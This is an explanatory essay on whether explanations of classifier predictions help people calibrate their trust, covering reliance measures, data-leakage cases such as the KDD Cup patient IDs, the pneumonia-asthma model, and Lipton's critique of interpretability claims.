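# Explaining a classifier's predictions, and whether explanations help people trust it the right amount

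## What it means to trust a classifier the right amount

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a text, a photograph or a patient's record, to one of a fixed set of classes. Mail programs use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary messages, and lenders use them to sort applicants by how likely they are to repay. In medicine, credit and the courts, a person often sees the classifier's prediction before making the decision, and has to judge when to follow the prediction and when to overrule it. Many researchers have argued that people would judge better if they also saw an explanation, such as which words in a text most influenced the prediction. To test that argument, researchers need to define the right amount of trust and measure whether people have it.

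### Training, testing and opacity

Developers build a classifier from examples whose classes they already know, rather than writing its rules by hand. A training procedure adjusts the classifier's parameters (the numbers that determine how it turns an input into a prediction) until most of its predictions match the known classes, called labels. A classifier with enough parameters can match its training examples perfectly and still fail on new ones, so developers set some examples aside before training and later count how many of these it classifies correctly. If it gets 900 of 1,000 right, its held-out accuracy is 90%.

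The held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples, which limits what anyone can conclude from a classifier's accuracy on them. Suppose that most wolves in a collection of photographs stand in snow and most dogs do not. A model that responds only to snow will do well on the training photographs and about as well on the held-out ones, which have the same snow, but it will misclassify a wolf on grass. Snow is a spurious signal here, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection with it.

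Someone who could follow how the model got from the photograph to its prediction would notice the problem, and some models are simple enough to follow. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes one that predicts apartment prices in New York and adds $350,000 for every extra bathroom. A linear classifier works the same way, but uses a cut-off to turn the sum into a class. A reader can compare the bathroom weight with what she knows about apartments, and object.

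A deep neural network usually has no single weight for snow that a user could object to. It passes the input through a series of layers, each of which computes many weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, such as replacing negative results with zero. Anyone who has the file can print every weight, but a weight in the middle of the network multiplies a quantity that already mixes many pixels. Later layers may then amplify, cancel or reverse its effect, depending on the rest of the photograph. Someone could repeat the whole calculation on paper and arrive at "wolf" without learning what in the photograph produced that answer. Researchers call such a model opaque, or a black box. A model can also be opaque just because it is large. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a user can hardly comprehend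 a prediction to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if she can inspect each weight.

### Trust and reliance

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trust in a prediction, which is the willingness to act on one output of a classifier, from trust in a model, which is the willingness to put the whole classifier into use. A hospital can be right to install a classifier that errs once in ten cases, even when a doctor there is right to disregard its prediction for a particular patient.

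Much of the later work on trust in AI draws on *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines such as autopilots and factory controllers. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. The review adopts a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Trust is the attitude in this model, and reliance, meaning how the person actually uses the machine, is the behaviour. An operator may trust a system but not rely on it, because she has no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

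Experiments support the distinction between saying you trust a model and following its predictions. In the first of the 2018 experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants estimated prices with the help of a model. Some saw a model with two features and visible weights, and others saw an opaque model with eight features. Those with the simple model reported slightly more confidence in its predictions (a quarter of a point on a five-point scale), but both groups' estimates were equally far from the model's. The difference in confidence did not recur in a nearly identical second experiment. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people judged whether university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI system. Their scores on a trust questionnaire correlated only weakly with how often they followed the advice (r =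 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). So if people report that explanations raised their trust, we still don't know whether they followed more predictions, or whether those were the right ones to follow.

In Lee and See's review, trust is calibrated when its level matches the machine's capability. Overtrust, where trust exceeds that capability, contributes to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Distrust, where trust falls short of the capability, contributes to disuse. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and undermined the benefit of having them.

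Trust has to do more than match a classifier's overall capability, and Lee and See add two further properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone who trusts a classifier with 60% accuracy almost as much as one with 95% has poor resolution. Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function of the machine, or to a particular moment or situation. A person needs specificity when she decides case by case whether to accept a prediction. If she knows that a model is right 80% of the time and has 80% confidence in every prediction, her trust in the model as a whole is well calibrated, but she can't tell which fifth of its predictions to reject. Writers on AI now often use "calibrated trust" in a stricter sense that includes this ability. Spillner and colleagues, for instance, want users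 to trust advice when it is correct and resist it when it is wrong.

Being suspicious of automation in general does not necessarily make people better at catching its failures. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, in one condition, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, only as a question for further study, that people inclined to trust may also be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine does.

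Lee and See name three kinds of information as a basis for trust: performance (what the machine does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Held-out accuracy is information about performance. An explanation of a prediction is meant to give information about process, which users of an opaque model otherwise lack. Lee and See thought that all three kinds could make trust more appropriate, but warned that providing the information would not be enough, because people must also be able to take it in.

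### Measures of reliance

Experimenters usually have each participant decide every case twice, once before seeing the model's prediction and once after. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, and 20 of them used such a sequence. The first decision allows researchers to separate the model's influence from coincidence. The common measures are these:

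| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Of all cases, the share in which the person's final decision is the same as the model's prediction |
| Switch rate | Of the cases in which the person's first decision differs from the prediction, the share in which she changes to the prediction |
| Overreliance | Of the wrong predictions, the share that the person follows |
| Underreliance | Of the right predictions, the share that the person rejects |
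| Relative AI reliance | Of the cases with a wrong first decision and a right prediction, the share in which the person changes to the prediction |
| Relative self-reliance | Of the cases with a right first decision and a wrong prediction, the share in which the person keeps her decision |

The agreement rate is the easiest measure to obtain, but also the easiest to misread. A person whose own first answers match the model's in 90 of 100 cases, and who never changes her mind, has an agreement rate of 90% and a switch rate of zero. She may not have looked at the model's predictions. For this reason, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a decision-maker takes the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the decision-maker's own. The two relative measures have the same restriction. *Biased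 Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the person's first decision matches the advice.

The switch rate doesn't measure whether switching was a good idea, but overreliance, underreliance and the relative measures do. Researchers dispute which of these measures is valid, and some use the same name for different counts. Raees and Papangelis, for example, give a formula for overreliance that counts only the cases where a person changes a correct first decision to a wrong one.

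For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice. Let u1 be a person's first estimate, m the model's, and u2 her final estimate. The weight of advice is

|u2 − u1| / |m − u1|,

the distance she moved as a fraction of the distance between her and the model. Suppose she first values an apartment at $800,000 and the model's figure is $1,000,000. If she stays at $800,000, the weight is 0. At $900,000, the average of the two, it is 0.5, and if she adopts the model's figure it is 1. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used it because a final estimate close to the model's can come about in two ways: the person moved a long way, or she was close from the start. The formula has no value when u1 equals m, the numerical counterpart of a case in which person and classifier already agree. It also ignores direction, so that a move down to $700,000 would count as 0.5 too. And a weight of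 1 is a mistake if the model's figure is badly wrong.

### Three people and one model

An invented example shows how these quantities are related. A classifier with two classes makes 100 predictions, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. Three people see the same predictions and accept or reject each one. Because there are only two classes, a person who rejects a wrong prediction gives the right answer.

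| | Person A | Person B | Person C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted (of 80) | 80 | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong predictions accepted (of 20) | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Agreement rate | 100% | 75% | 93% |
| Overreliance | 100% | 25% | 75% |
| Underreliance | 0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Correct final decisions | 80 | 85 | 83 |

Person A accepts every prediction and so gets the same score as the model. Person B rejects ten right predictions but catches 15 of the 20 errors, and ends with 85. Person C agrees with the model more often than B, 93 times against 75, but ends with only 83. An experimenter who looked only at agreement would conclude that C used the model better than B. A change to the display that made B behave like C would then look like a gain in trust, even though it led to two fewer correct decisions.

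C made too few rejections, but C's were justified more often (five of seven) than B's (15 of 25).

The arithmetic holds generally. Let p be the model's accuracy, O the person's overreliance and U her underreliance. Her own accuracy is then

p(1 − U) + (1 − p)(1 − O).

This is higher than p only if (1 − p)(1 − O) is greater than pU, which means she must reject more wrong predictions than right ones. That becomes harder as the model improves, because it makes fewer wrong predictions. With a model that is right 80% of the time, she must reject wrong predictions at more than four times the rate at which she rejects right ones, and with a model that is right 95% of the time, at more than 19 times the rate.

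We can't tell much about how accurate people's decisions are just from how often they agree with a model. A person who accepts 75 of this model's 100 predictions could get anywhere from 55 right, if all her rejections are mistaken, to 95 right, if she catches every error. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which a model is right two times in three, people follow it two times in three, and their joint accuracy can be anywhere between 33.3% and 100%.

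Participants in a study by Spillner and colleagues were close to that situation. The simulated system was right on 11 of 15 cases, or 73%. On average, people agreed with it 73% of the time, and 73% of their final decisions were correct. Those averages imply that a typical participant accepted about nine of the 11 right predictions and two of the four wrong ones, and so rejected about as many right predictions as wrong ones. Among participants who decided before seeing the advice, 67% of first decisions were correct. Final decisions were more accurate than that, but no more accurate than the system, so the group did not reach complementary performance, in which a person and a model together do better than either does alone.

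## Why high test accuracy is not enough: the argument for explanations

Prospective users of a classifier often know only its held-out accuracy, which can greatly overstate how well it will perform in use. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that users also need explanations, meaning text or pictures that show how the parts of an input relate to the prediction. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, with a weight for each. A doctor can compare this list with what she knows about the disease.

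### The argument step by step

Ribeiro and colleagues make their case in continuous prose. As a list of premises and a conclusion, it runs as follows:

1. Held-out data come from the same source as the training data and can have the same flaws.
2. If they do, the classifier's held-out accuracy is higher than its accuracy in use.
3. People who know the field have knowledge that the classifier lacks.
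4. An explanation shows them what a prediction rests on, so that they can apply this knowledge to it.
5. Therefore people who see explanations make better decisions about which predictions and which models to trust.

The first premise is empirical. A single case proves that such flaws can occur, but it is harder to establish how often they do. The second premise holds only for flaws that a classifier can exploit, such as the snow behind the wolves. Random labelling errors in the held-out data would lower its score instead. How much a given flaw inflates the score is also an empirical question.

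The third premise is also empirical, and it is truer in some fields than in others. For example, doctors know a good deal about flu symptoms, but perhaps nobody knows which of several thousand blood markers should predict a rare disease.

The fourth premise requires that the explanation be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model does, and that the reader understand it. Ribeiro and colleagues state both conditions. They ask only that the explanation match the model's behaviour on inputs similar to the one in question, because they think it often can't be faithful to the whole model without being a complete description of it.

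Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if people also use explanations to tell right predictions from wrong ones. A doctor might instead take a tidy list of symptoms as a sign that the classifier is competent, and accept more of its predictions, right or wrong. At this point, Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier findings that explanations can increase people's acceptance of movie recommendations and other automated systems. Those findings concern only acceptance, so they don't show that people use explanations to tell which predictions are right.

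### The patient ID that predicted cancer

The best-known flaw shared by training and held-out data is leakage. *Leakage in Data Mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich, 2011) defines it as information about the target (the thing to be predicted) that gets into the data when the model should not have it. Ribeiro and colleagues use the paper's example of a dataset in which a patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis.

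Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, describe such a case first-hand. They won the 2008 KDD Cup, an annual data-mining competition, which that year concerned the detection of breast cancer in mammograms. Siemens Medical Solutions, the organiser, supplied training data on 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. The ID numbers fell into three separate ranges:

| Patient ID | Patients | Share with cancer |
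|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| Above 4,000,000 | 1,044 | 1.7% |

Within the last range, all 18 patients with cancer had numbers between 4,000,000 and 4,870,000, and only three healthy patients did. So without looking at any images, a model could pick out one group in which 36% had cancer and another in which 86% did, compared with 7% of all patients.

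The pattern also held in the competition's test data, so a model that used it would score well there too. Rosset and colleagues suspected that the data came from several institutions, for example a screening centre with few cancers and a treatment centre with many. The organisers later explained that they had combined examples from different periods to get more cancer cases. A hospital that installed the model would number its patients in its own way, so the numbers would no longer help the model.

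Ribeiro and colleagues say this problem would be extremely hard to find from the predictions and the raw data, but much easier to find with explanations, because the patient ID would appear in them. They are probably right about explanations, but Rosset and colleagues did find the pattern in the raw data. They used exploratory data analysis, in which an analyst looks through the data with few preconceptions and asks where each pattern comes from. They then deliberately added the ID to their model because they were trying to win. Rosset and colleagues still consider leaks very hard to detect, and were not certain they had found all of them.

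Another competition that Rosset and colleagues won that year, about pneumonia caught in hospital, had a less obvious leak. The organisers had deleted the pneumonia codes from the patients' records, so patients whose only diagnosis was pneumonia were left with a medical record containing no diagnosis. In the test data, every such record belonged to a pneumonia case. Rosset and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). One of their models reached 0.80 when it treated the number of diagnosis codes as a quantity, and 0.88 when it treated the number as a category, which allowed "none" to have its own weight.

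An explanation of that second model could have listed "no diagnosis codes" as evidence for pneumonia, which a doctor might have found strange. But the team also got 0.88 without giving the model any feature designed to capture the leak. They concluded that their software, which built features automatically from several linked tables, had probably captured the leak in some other form. An explanation based on those features might have contained nothing as obviously wrong as a patient ID.

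### Clicks and returning readers

A classifier can also be as accurate as its test score suggests and still be a bad choice, because its owner wants something other than accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a website that recommends articles. The site wants readers to keep coming back, which its developers may be unable to measure while building the model, but they can measure how well it predicts clicks, for example. If explanations show that the model relies heavily on features typical of clickbait, a developer who thinks clickbait drives readers away may prefer a less accurate model that doesn't rely on them so heavily.

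The second premise does not apply here because the accuracy figure is correct. The explanation helps only if the developer is right about clickbait, and it gives her no evidence about whether she is.

Sometimes a better measure than accuracy can serve the same purpose as an explanation. In the KDD Cup data, a model that declared every patient healthy would have been correct for about 93% of them. The organisers therefore scored one task by how many of the cancer patients a model found while raising 0.2 to 0.3 false alarms per image, roughly the number they thought physicians would be willing to check. In another task, entrants had to list patients who were certainly healthy, and a single cancer patient on the list disqualified the entry.

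### Pneumonia and asthma

The case that writers on medical AI cite most often began in the mid-1990s, in a large American project on the cost of health care. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe it in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability. An AUC of 0.86 means that if we picked at random one patient who died and one who survived, the networks would give the higher risk to the one who died 86% of the time.

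The researchers also tried a program that learned readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals had usually admitted these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Without hospital care, they would have been at much higher risk. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

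The researchers inferred that the neural networks must have learned to rate asthma as protective, since simpler methods had, although nobody observed this pattern inside the networks. They knew several ways to repair a network, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining it without asthma patients. But they worried about similar patterns they could not see. For instance, pregnant women might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might then rate pregnancy as protective. So they went ahead only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

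Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a newer kind of readable model. The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died, with 46 features for each patient. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Their model has the form

g(E[y]) = β0 + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fij(xi, xj).

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and g converts it to log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of dying to the probability of surviving. β0 is a baseline. Each fj is a curve that the model learns for one feature, such as age, and each fij is a surface for a pair of features. Because the model only adds these terms, a doctor can view each one as a graph. For example, a temperature above 41.5°C adds about one or more to the log odds, and adding one raises a risk of 10% to about 23%.

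| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forests (many decision trees that vote) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (trees added one after another to correct earlier errors) | 0.849 |
| Additive model with single features only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pairs of features | 0.858 |

The readable model did best, although all five models scored within 0.015 of one another. The comparison did not include a neural network, and in the 1990s neural networks had beaten logistic regression on this dataset by about 0.02. Caruana and colleagues got a similar result on a much larger problem, predicting which of about 100,000 patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Their model scored 0.783 and LogitBoost scored 0.784.

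The new model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, and this was visible in its asthma graph. Caruana and colleagues describe repairing the model by deleting the asthma term or having an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The test data could not have shown that either repair was an improvement. The asthma patients in the test set had also received intensive care, so a corrected model would probably score slightly worse on them. Someone had to know from medicine that the correction was right.

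In a keynote talk, Caruana (2017) argued as a general rule that even a model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95 on test data, would not be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it. The pneumonia case supports the first three premises of the argument but only partly supports the fourth, because the experts were reading a transparent model, the kind that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues high-stakes decisions call for. Ribeiro and colleagues want to explain models that nobody can read directly, and those explanations may not accurately reflect how the model makes its predictions.

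### The case for validation in use

Critics reply that people should trust a model because it demonstrably works, whether or not anyone can explain it. Doctors already accept this for drugs. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism is still uncertain. Convincing explanations have also misled them. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that less drastic operations worked just as well.

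If readable models are less accurate, a preference for them may also lead to deaths. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) reports that several writers have called this preference a possible "lethal prejudice", and defends interpretable models against the charge. The pneumonia project may have done some of this harm when it chose a readable model with an AUC of 0.77 over a model with an AUC of 0.86. By 2015, on the data that Caruana and colleagues used, choosing a readable model meant giving up little or no accuracy.

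Other objections concern explanations of opaque models. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports the view of Babic and colleagues that such an explanation comes from a second, simpler function, while the opaque one still makes the decision. In a position paper, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) turn this into a dilemma. If the second model matched the first completely, the first would not be opaque and would need no explanation. If it doesn't match completely, it is unfaithful, or nobody knows how faithful it is. But an explanation can be accurate for one patient and others like her without describing the whole model, which weakens the dilemma. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, goes further and claims that even approximate explanations can make clinicians and AI more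 accurate together, an empirical claim that experiments have to settle.

Afroogh and colleagues propose replacing such explanations with verification, in which qualified experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes without making claims about how it works inside. They do not object to transparent models, and they accept that explanation tools are useful to developers looking for faults.

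Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at MIT and one of the paper's authors, had made a similar distinction in 2021, when she and other colleagues called current methods of explainable AI a "false hope" for health care. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), they think explanations can help people examine a model in general but not judge a single case, because users often can't tell whether the explanation of that case is sensible and fall back on intuition. This view accepts what Ribeiro and colleagues conclude about trust in models but rejects what they conclude about trust in predictions. The patient ID and the asthma rule don't settle the disagreement, because in both cases specialists were examining a whole dataset or model, with no patient waiting.

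Cinà and colleagues accept the objection for images. If an explanation highlights the area around a kidney, a doctor can't know whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. They think patient records are different because an entry such as a glucose level has a clear meaning, and a clinician can judge whether it should matter.

Some advocates of explanations agree that they can't replace clinical trials, but argue that the two can be used together. Trials are slow and expensive, their participants often differ from the patients doctors see in practice, and their results go out of date. An explanation may lead developers to discard an implausible model before it reaches a trial. It can also suggest which patient characteristics researchers should balance between the groups they compare.

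### Which failures validation would have caught

"Validation" can mean several things. Developers can run a model silently, so that it makes predictions about new patients but nobody acts on them, and later compare the predictions with what happened. Or they can run a trial in which people act on the predictions, and compare the results with those of ordinary practice. Rosset and colleagues recommend an early run under real conditions as a way to detect leaks. Applied to the four failures described above, the methods would probably have fared as follows:

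| Failure | Held-out data | Silent run | Trial | Reading the model or an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient ID | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught, if the ID appears |
| Deleted pneumonia codes | Missed | Caught | Caught | Uncertain |
| Clickbait | Missed | Missed | Caught, if the trial tracks returning readers for long enough | Caught, if the developer is right about clickbait |
| Asthma | Missed | Missed | Caught, if enough asthma patients take part | Caught by someone who knows the medicine |

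Critics of explanation have a good case on the two leaks. Running the model at another hospital, with its predictions hidden from staff, would have shown that it did worse than expected. This would have posed no risk to patients, and nobody would have had to guess which feature was at fault.

Testing the model in hospitals might not reveal its error about asthma. In a silent run, where the model's predictions don't affect care, doctors would keep sending asthma patients to intensive care, most of those patients would survive, and the model's low risk scores would look correct. The error could show up only in a trial where hospitals followed the model and asthma patients died after being sent home. Even then, researchers might miss it, because the average result could be good if the model improved decisions for everyone else. To see the harm, they would have to examine asthma patients separately,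 and they would need a reason to pick out that group. Researchers in the 1990s had one because they could read a rule about asthma.

A defender of validation could answer that the project trained its models to predict the wrong thing. The models predicted which patients would die under the usual care, but hospitals needed to know which would die if sent home. A careful researcher might have noticed the difference before training anything.

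A readable model also does not guarantee that its readers will notice its flaws. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and they suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause. The researchers of the 1990s also had readable models but had not recognised either problem.

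## Lipton's critique of claims about interpretability

Researchers use "interpretability" for both the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, which doctors can read directly, and the explanations of Ribeiro and colleagues, which give doctors information about single predictions but leave the model as opaque as before. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton, then at the University of California, San Diego, objected that the word covered these different ideas and several others, and that authors rarely specified which one they meant. He had made part of the argument a year earlier in *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), a post on the data-science site KDnuggets, and he published a revised version of the 2016 paper under the same title in 2018.

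### Why people ask for more than accuracy

Many papers declared their models interpretable without further argument. Lipton concluded from the literature that the term had no clear meaning, rather than a definition that everyone agreed on but nobody had written down. Researchers gave different and sometimes conflicting reasons for wanting interpretability, and used the word for techniques with no obvious property in common.

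To find out what people want when they ask for interpretability, Lipton starts with how researchers score classifiers. Accuracy, AUC and similar measures need only the predictions and the true labels. If someone has these scores and still asks for an interpretation, they probably care about something the scores leave out. Lipton thinks this happens when good performance on test data doesn't reflect the real consequences of using a model. For example, an employer wants a hiring algorithm to choose productive people, but also to be legal and ethical, and nobody knows how to write a function that measures ethics.

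The test data may also differ from the conditions in which people will use the model. In the 2018 version, Lipton gives the example of a set of images in which the only orange objects are basketballs, which is similar to the example of the wolves in snow.

### Four meanings of trust

Lipton finds five aims in the literature: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. Ribeiro and colleagues emphasise trust, which Lipton thinks can mean at least four things.

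Trust can mean confidence that a model will perform well. In that sense, Lipton says, a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy, and interpretability has no purpose. This is a good reply to anyone who demands explanations of a model that has performed well in use, but a weaker one to Ribeiro and colleagues, who worry that held-out accuracy overstates accuracy in use.

Trust can also mean comfort. People may feel more at ease with a model they understand, even if understanding it serves no obvious purpose. A questionnaire about trust in a model might measure only this feeling.

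When a model's training goals differ from the goals it is used for, trust may mean confidence that the model will serve the latter. Lipton's example is a model that forecasts crime to help police decide where to send officers. We might trust it to forecast accurately but not to correct for racial bias in the training data, or for its own part in over-policing some neighbourhoods.

Finally, trust can mean being comfortable with handing over control. Lipton argues that this requires knowing which examples a model gets right, as well as how often it is right. Suppose a doctor and a two-class classifier each diagnose 90 of 100 patients correctly. If they are wrong about the same ten patients, the hospital loses no accuracy by letting the classifier decide, and the doctor would catch none of its mistakes by checking its work. If they are wrong about different patients, at least one of them is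 right about each patient, so a doctor who knew when to overrule the classifier would get all 100 right.

This last meaning is the closest to calibrated trust. But people can learn where a model goes wrong without any explanation of how it works. For example, a hospital could count the classifier's errors separately for children, adults and the elderly.

### The other four aims

Researchers looking for causes often examine what a model has learned. A regression may show a strong association between smoking and lung cancer, or between thalidomide and birth defects. Models are trained only to predict well, so an association could come from a third factor that nobody recorded. Lipton thinks interpreting models might still suggest hypotheses for scientists to test.

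Transferability is a model's ability to cope with conditions that differ from those in its training data. Using a model can itself change the conditions, as it would have done for asthma patients in the pneumonia project. Lipton also gives the example of FICO, an American credit-scoring company that cited interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression. One of the model's features is the debt ratio, which a borrower can improve by asking for a higher credit limit while spending as before. Her score then rises although she is no more able to repay a loan. So a readable model can also fail when conditions change, and people who understand how it calculates scores may cause that change.

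Lipton uses "informativeness" to mean that a model should give a human decision-maker useful information. He compares the model to an advisor whose PhD student asks where to submit a paper. If the advisor only names a conference, she can't combine his knowledge with her own. A diagnostic model might help a doctor by showing her similar past patients, even if she learns nothing about how the model works.

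Courts use predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend, and a high accuracy or AUC gives little assurance that those predictions don't discriminate by race. Lipton read European Union rules as giving people a right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision and a way to contest it. For people to contest a decision, he argues, the explanation must contain claims that they could show to be false, and officials must be able to change the decision if they do. He found little about this in published work on interpretability. An explanation that serves one of the five aims may be useless for another. For example, a list of similar past applicants might inform a loan officer but would give a rejected applicant nothing to dispute.

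### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton divides the methods that people call interpretable into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else we can learn from it. He admits the division is not absolute. He further divides transparency into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A large model may need only a few calculations for each prediction. For example, a decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. If every path has ten questions, the tree can have 1,024 end points. A person could work out the prediction for one patient in ten steps but could not keep the whole tree in mind. Lipton concludes that no family of models is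 interpretable by nature. A linear model with thousands of features, or a very deep tree, may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. For example, a question in a decision tree might pick out "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a weight in a linear model might represent how strongly a feature is associated with the label. Models with anonymous or heavily processed inputs are not decomposable.

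Even when the inputs are familiar, Lipton warns, a weight can depend on which other features the developer included. His example is a model of flu risk in which the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the features also cover old age, infancy and weak immune systems. Invented numbers show how this can happen:

| | Vaccinated | Of these, caught flu | Not vaccinated | Of these, caught flu |
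|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| 65 and under | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) | 1,000 | 72 (7.2%) |

Vaccination halves the risk in both age groups. But older people catch flu more often and are more likely to be vaccinated, so vaccinated people have more flu overall. A linear model therefore gives vaccination a positive weight if age is left out and a negative weight if it is included. In a similar case from Lipton's 2015 post, a model that predicts diabetes gives little weight to sugar intake once it includes blood glucose, a much better predictor. The model may even give a negative weight to a feature that intuitively seems harmful.

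This weakens the argument that experts can judge a model by comparing it with what they know. A doctor who saw the positive weight for vaccination might conclude that the model was broken, even though it had correctly learned the pattern in its data. The weight is fine in a model used to estimate how many patients will come in with flu, but not in one used to decide whom to vaccinate.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training algorithm. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single best set of weights, even with data nobody has seen yet. This may reassure a company whose software retrains a model every night. Deep learning's training methods work well in practice, but researchers can't guarantee in advance that they will work on a new problem. As Lipton noted in 2015, users who ask for interpretability rarely mean algorithmic transparency, because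 they want to understand the model and not the algorithm that produced it.

Human beings, he points out, are not transparent in any of these three senses.

### Four kinds of post-hoc explanation

Lipton regards the explanations people give for their decisions as post-hoc. People may make a decision by one process and later explain it by another. He describes four forms of post-hoc explanation for models.

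In one system that produces text explanations, one model learned to choose actions and a second learned to explain the first model's strategy. The researchers trained the second model to imitate human players' explanations, so its output could sound plausible without describing what the first model did.

Visualisations are pictures of what a model has learned. Researchers at Google altered images to strengthen the response of chosen nodes in an image classifier. Dogs' faces appeared all over some of the pictures, probably because the training images included so many animals.

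Local explanations describe only how a model behaves near one input. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the pixels where a small change would most affect the output. Lipton cautions that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. He also counts Ribeiro and colleagues' method as a local explanation, since it fits a simple linear model to an opaque model's behaviour near one input.

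Explanations by example point to similar cases. A program that classifies a tumour as malignant might support this by showing other tumours that its network represents in nearly the same way. Doctors do something similar when they cite case studies to support a treatment.

In the 2018 version, Lipton adds the complaint that nobody had established what makes any of these explanations correct. Some researchers avoided the problem by asking people which explanations they preferred. But people may well prefer an explanation that is wrong about the model, particularly if it agrees with what they already believe.

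### Linear models and deep networks

From this analysis Lipton draws four conclusions. One is that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep neural networks. Applying his three kinds of transparency to typical models gives roughly these results:

| | Small linear model, familiar features | Linear model, thousands of processed features | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Yes | No | Rarely |
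| Decomposability | Yes | No | Inputs only |
| Algorithmic transparency | Yes | Yes | No |

The small linear model does better than the deep network in every row, so Lipton's conclusion depends on the large linear model. He argues that the large model is often the relevant one to compare with a network, because linear models may need many hand-built features to match the network's accuracy. In his own work on clinical records, linear models came close to a neural network only with such features.

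Lipton adds that developers must often choose between algorithmic transparency, which linear models have, and decomposability, which deep networks keep because they work on raw inputs. This overstates how decomposable networks are. By his own definition, a model is decomposable only if its inputs, parameters and calculations all make sense, and the weights in the middle of a deep network do not. His case for networks is stronger on post-hoc explanation, because researchers can visualize the representations that networks learn or use them to find similar examples. His conclusion is therefore correct as worded, but it is not a reason to prefer a deep network to a small linear model that is equally accurate.

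### Matching the claim to the test

Lipton also concludes that anyone who calls a model interpretable should define the term. If they mean a form of transparency, he says, they can show directly that the model has it. If they mean post-hoc explanation, they should state its purpose and give evidence that the explanation achieves it. He is too optimistic about transparency. We can count a model's features directly, but only an experiment can establish whether people can follow the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues later ran such experiments on linear models.

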